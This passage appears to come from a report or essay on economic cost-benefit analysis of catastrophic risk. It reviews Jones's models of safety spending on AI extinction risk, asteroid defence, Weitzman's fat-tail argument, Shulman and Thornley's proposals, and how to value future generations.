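An analyst can at least attempt an ICAF for a filter or a DNA-screening rule, because each has a cost and an effect that can be roughly estimated. Some economists have asked more broadly what share of national income a country should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the value American agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, more than a year's US output per head (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5 per cent of output a year.

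Jones compares the risk from AI with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of its output while people stayed at home to avoid the virus. Jones argues that people have already given up a lot to avoid a smaller risk, but doesn't claim that they gave up the right amount.

The $100,000 is the most that removing the whole risk would be worth. How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves.

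### The rule and its results

In Jones's model, a representative person divides their income between consumption and safety. They should keep spending on safety until the last dollar of lost consumption matters as much as the extra chance of survival it buys. This gives the rule:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

- s is the share of output to spend on safety.
- η is how well spending works, measured as the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent.
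- δ is the risk of extinction.
- v is the value of a person's remaining life, divided by what they consume in a year. At $10 million and $56,000 it is about 180.

With a deliberately low η of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 per cent of its output.

The full model lets η change as spending rises. In the baseline, AI carries a single 1 per cent risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The table shows the results from the March 2025 version.

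| Assumption | Share of output to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2 per cent and the other inputs over similarly wide ranges. The justified spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output a year. It was at least 1 per cent in two thirds of the runs, but zero in a third.

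The model gives zero when the first dollar spent on safety is worth less than a dollar of consumption. As an approximation, this happens when:

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate, T is the number of years before the risk arrives, and W is the value, in years of output, of eliminating all the removable risk. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3 and the country should spend nothing.

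### A cost per death averted

The 15.8 per cent is hard to reconcile with Jones's other figures. Removing all the removable risk is worth 60 per cent of one year's output. Spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years would cost 158 per cent of a year's output, more than two and a half times as much, and would remove only two thirds of that risk.

The likely reason is that the model measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which overstates the return on safety spending by a factor of about ten. With both in years, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the right amount to spend is zero.

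An ICAF avoids this problem because it requires only the assumption about how much the spending reduces the risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones assumes that spending a year's output reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Spending $85,000 per person for a cut of 0.25 percentage points works out at $85,000 ÷ 0.0025 = $34 million per death averted, a proportion factor of 3.4. An ordinary investor would refuse to spend that much, but a British pipeline operator using UKOPA's limit of 10 would have to.

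Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so the $34 million figure depends on an untested assumption about its effectiveness. Jones's more modest conclusion may well hold anyway. In January 2026, according to Gilson (2026), Jones still recommended spending at least 1 per cent of output, or more than $310 billion a year. Ten years at that rate would cost about $8,500 per person. To be justified at $10 million per death averted, the spending would need to cut the risk by 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk. It seems reasonable to hope for a reduction of that size.

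### Why this is a budget and not a permission

Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the baseline, a 0.67 per cent chance of extinction remains after the spending. Spread over ten years, that is a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,500 for each person, nearly seven times HSE's upper limit for a member of the public.

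The model and a tolerability limit differ most clearly when no amount of money would make AI safer. The model's optimal safety budget is then zero and the entire risk remains, whereas the limit would require the operator to stop.

*The Economics of p(doom)* summarises a similar economic model in which the representative person can refuse the technology. In most cases that person spends heavily on safety, but in some they would prefer that nobody developed it. Lashkari, responding to Jones's paper in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that deciding how much to spend on safety is hard to separate from deciding whether to develop AI, because most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how AI develops. A one-year delay, for instance, is a safety measure whose main drawback is the lost benefit of AI.

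### When AI also lowers the death rate

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) studies whether to permit a hypothetical AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The table gives the highest acceptable chance in the model for each level of risk aversion. Risk aversion, in the first column, is the same kind of measure as ε in the J-value.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and yearly death rate halved | Unlimited consumption at once |
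|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, extra consumption soon stops adding much to a person's welfare, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 1 or below, the model implies that unlimited consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Thomas and Waddington use a risk aversion of 0.91 for the J-value, so a planner who borrowed their figure for this purpose would reach that conclusion.

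Longer lives change the result because they don't lose their value in the same way. Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly chance of death from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The model discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, so a life is worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years without AI and 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.005) = 67 with it. A 75 per cent chance of 67 discounted years equals 50 for certain, so longer life alone justifies a 25 per cent risk of extinction.

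That arithmetic is sound for one person who would choose the gamble, but it is a poor basis for letting a company take the gamble on everyone's behalf. Poorer people gain more from growth and might accept more risk than richer ones, and many people would refuse at any odds. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports that Jones also suspects the entrepreneurs building AI tolerate more risk than the average person. He calls his results neither predictive nor prescriptive.

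The model also offers too stark a choice, between using AI now and never using it, although Jones accepts that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. If a ten-year delay cut the risk of extinction from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, most people would surely rather wait, even though both figures are below the 26.5 per cent cut-off. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an extension of Jones's model for non-economists, adds the option of a pause. It also allows for economic growth from sources other than AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

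### A price for small risks applied to a large one

Both of Jones's papers take the value of a prevented death from risks of roughly 1 in 10,000, the size that agencies usually study. For risks that small, the amount people will pay to remove a risk rises in proportion to its size. This can't hold for large risks, because people would have to pay $5 million to remove a 50 per cent risk, and hardly anyone has that much.

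Jones's earlier paper allows a rough check on how soon the proportion breaks down. It values a year of life at six times a year's consumption. With risk aversion of 2 and no economic growth, the largest share of lifetime consumption that a person would give up to remove a risk δ is:

Share = 6δ ÷ (1 + 6δ)

| Risk removed | Share if payment rises in proportion | Share from the formula | Implied value of a prevented death |
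|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | $10 million |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | $9.4 million |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | $6.3 million |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | $2.5 million |

For a 1 per cent risk, the usual value is only slightly too high, so Jones's simple calculation is still roughly right. For a 10 per cent risk, which is the chance of extinction that some AI researchers give, the usual value overstates willingness to pay by more than half. The formula assumes that people can spread the payment over their whole lives. If they had to pay within ten years, what they can afford would limit their willingness to pay at a lower level of risk.

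But this is what people would pay to escape a danger. A company that creates the danger arguably owes them compensation, and the amount they would demand for each percentage point of risk rises, rather than falls, as the risk grows. On the same assumptions, a person would want about 6 per cent more consumption for life to accept a 1 per cent risk, and triple their current consumption to accept a 10 per cent risk. No amount would be enough for a risk above 1 in 7. Using willingness to pay for a large risk therefore favours whoever imposes it.

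Extinction is also hard to value because everyone would die together. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones has to treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths, but society may not value it that way. Jones concedes in an earlier paper that many people see a 10 per cent chance of extinction as different from the certain death of 10 per cent of the population.

Chevalier looks for evidence in asteroid defence, such as NASA's deliberate change to the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022. Chevalier guesses that American efforts have halved the risk from asteroids big enough to devastate the country, which would lower each American's chance of dying over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, this would prevent about 4,100 expected deaths, at a cost of $3 billion on a generous estimate. That is around $0.75 million per death averted, a tenth of the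 $7.5 million that Jones would use for a risk ten years away.

Chevalier treats the $0.75 million as the value that the government placed on a life, but it is an ICAF, and a low ICAF may only mean that the government found a cheap way to save lives. It shows a low valuation only if NASA could have bought more protection at the same price and the government declined, so Chevalier has to assume that further spending would work equally well. In a 2023 survey, only 9 per cent of Americans thought NASA should not undertake asteroid defence, so indifference probably does not explain the small budget. Chevalier also suggests that the public struggles to judge very small probabilities, and that countries leave the spending to others because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone.

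### Losses with no upper limit

At $10 million per death, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a 1 per cent chance of that many deaths would be an expected loss of $800 trillion. These figures are finite, but Weitzman (2008) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail for some catastrophes because the expected loss has no finite value.

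Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 trillion, and the probability halves each time the loss doubles. A $2 trillion loss then has a 1 in 20 chance, a $4 trillion loss 1 in 40, and so on. Each step adds another $100 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows as long as the analyst keeps including larger losses. If the probability instead fell to a quarter at each step, the additions would be $100 billion, $50 billion, $25 billion and so on, and the total would never exceed $200 billion. Statisticians call the first pattern "fat-tailed".

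Weitzman thought fat tails were hard to avoid when nobody understands a danger well. An analyst who isn't sure how the climate works has to give some weight to the possibility that it is far more dangerous than the best estimate suggests. This makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be under any single well-understood model, and new data doesn't fully remove the effect. Risk aversion gives these outcomes even more weight, because each further loss hurts more as people get poorer.

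Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that Weitzman was right to stress the choice of probability distribution but that the result holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010) explained that it requires both a fat tail and strong risk aversion. Weitzman (2011) answered that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about their particular form.

For deaths among people alive today, Nordhaus's argument is stronger. HSE's line for large accidents is fat-tailed, since accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, but the expected loss is still finite because no accident can kill more than the 8 billion people alive. An infinite expected loss would also be useless for choosing between safeguards, because every measure that reduced the risk at all would have an ICAF of zero, whether it was a cheap filter or a worldwide ban.

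Weitzman's practical warning still applies, because an analyst's assumptions about the rarest cases can determine the result, as they can for the average death toll in the biological forecasts.

### $400 billion for a list of measures

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more than they do now. Unlike Jones, they name the measures they would fund.

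1. Risk. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent per decade.

2. Exposure. They count catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion of the world's people, then fewer than 9 billion. Each American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within the decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

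3. Cost. Vaccine research, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear agreements, AI safety research and similar measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

4. Effect. The measures cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.

5. Value. At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US transport department uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

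The ICAF is $400 billion ÷ 181,500, or about $2.2 million. Discounting the lives as well raises it to $4.3 million. The package passes at either figure, without applying a proportion factor or counting anyone outside the United States.

The fourth step is the weak one. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large number of worlds like ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They think 5 in 1,000 is more likely. But if the true figure were below about 0.6 in 1,000, the package would fail their test.

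The evidence is better for pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so this would reduce the risk by about a fifth. The proposed pandemic measures would cost less than $32 billion a year, and the case for them does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster.

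AI makes up very little of the package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, or $1 billion a year, while Jones recommends at least $310 billion a year. Both support spending more than governments do now, but Jones's figure is more than 300 times larger. The smaller sum is much easier to defend because it would fund research that already exists. Jones has suggested a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, but has no list of projects that could absorb $310 billion a year.

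### Counting people who don't exist yet

None of these calculations depends on future generations. Longtermists, who focus on humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be far worse than 8 billion deaths because it would also prevent an enormous number of future lives. An ICAF can't include those lives because it counts only deaths. An analyst could value them separately, but their value would soon far exceed everything else in the calculation. If a trillion future people counted for $1 million each, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth $1 trillion.

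Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots", because a government that followed it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Voters would soon remove it. Some longtermists reply that many moral views treat ending humanity as an especially grave wrong, so preventing it deserves extra effort even from people who reject the most demanding conclusions.

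Shulman and Thornley also think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction almost as much, because the best measures already pass it and each one leaves less risk for the next to reduce. Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and a 10 per cent chance of then ending civilisation, a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories halve the first chance, which cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Early detection halves the second, but once the laboratories are safer this cuts the total by only 0.25 points. The example makes diminishing returns plausible, but "almost as much" is their judgement, and they don't put a number on it.

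In Jones's earlier model, giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings unlimited consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because future generations would also live longer. A planner could therefore use concern for future people to justify either stopping AI or accepting a very high risk from it.

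Shulman and Thornley would instead let citizens decide how much the distant future is worth to them. Governments would count the ordinary benefits plus what people are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans gave an average of $5 each, this would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges where survivors could restart civilisation.

Finding out what people would pay may be difficult. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they also asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today.
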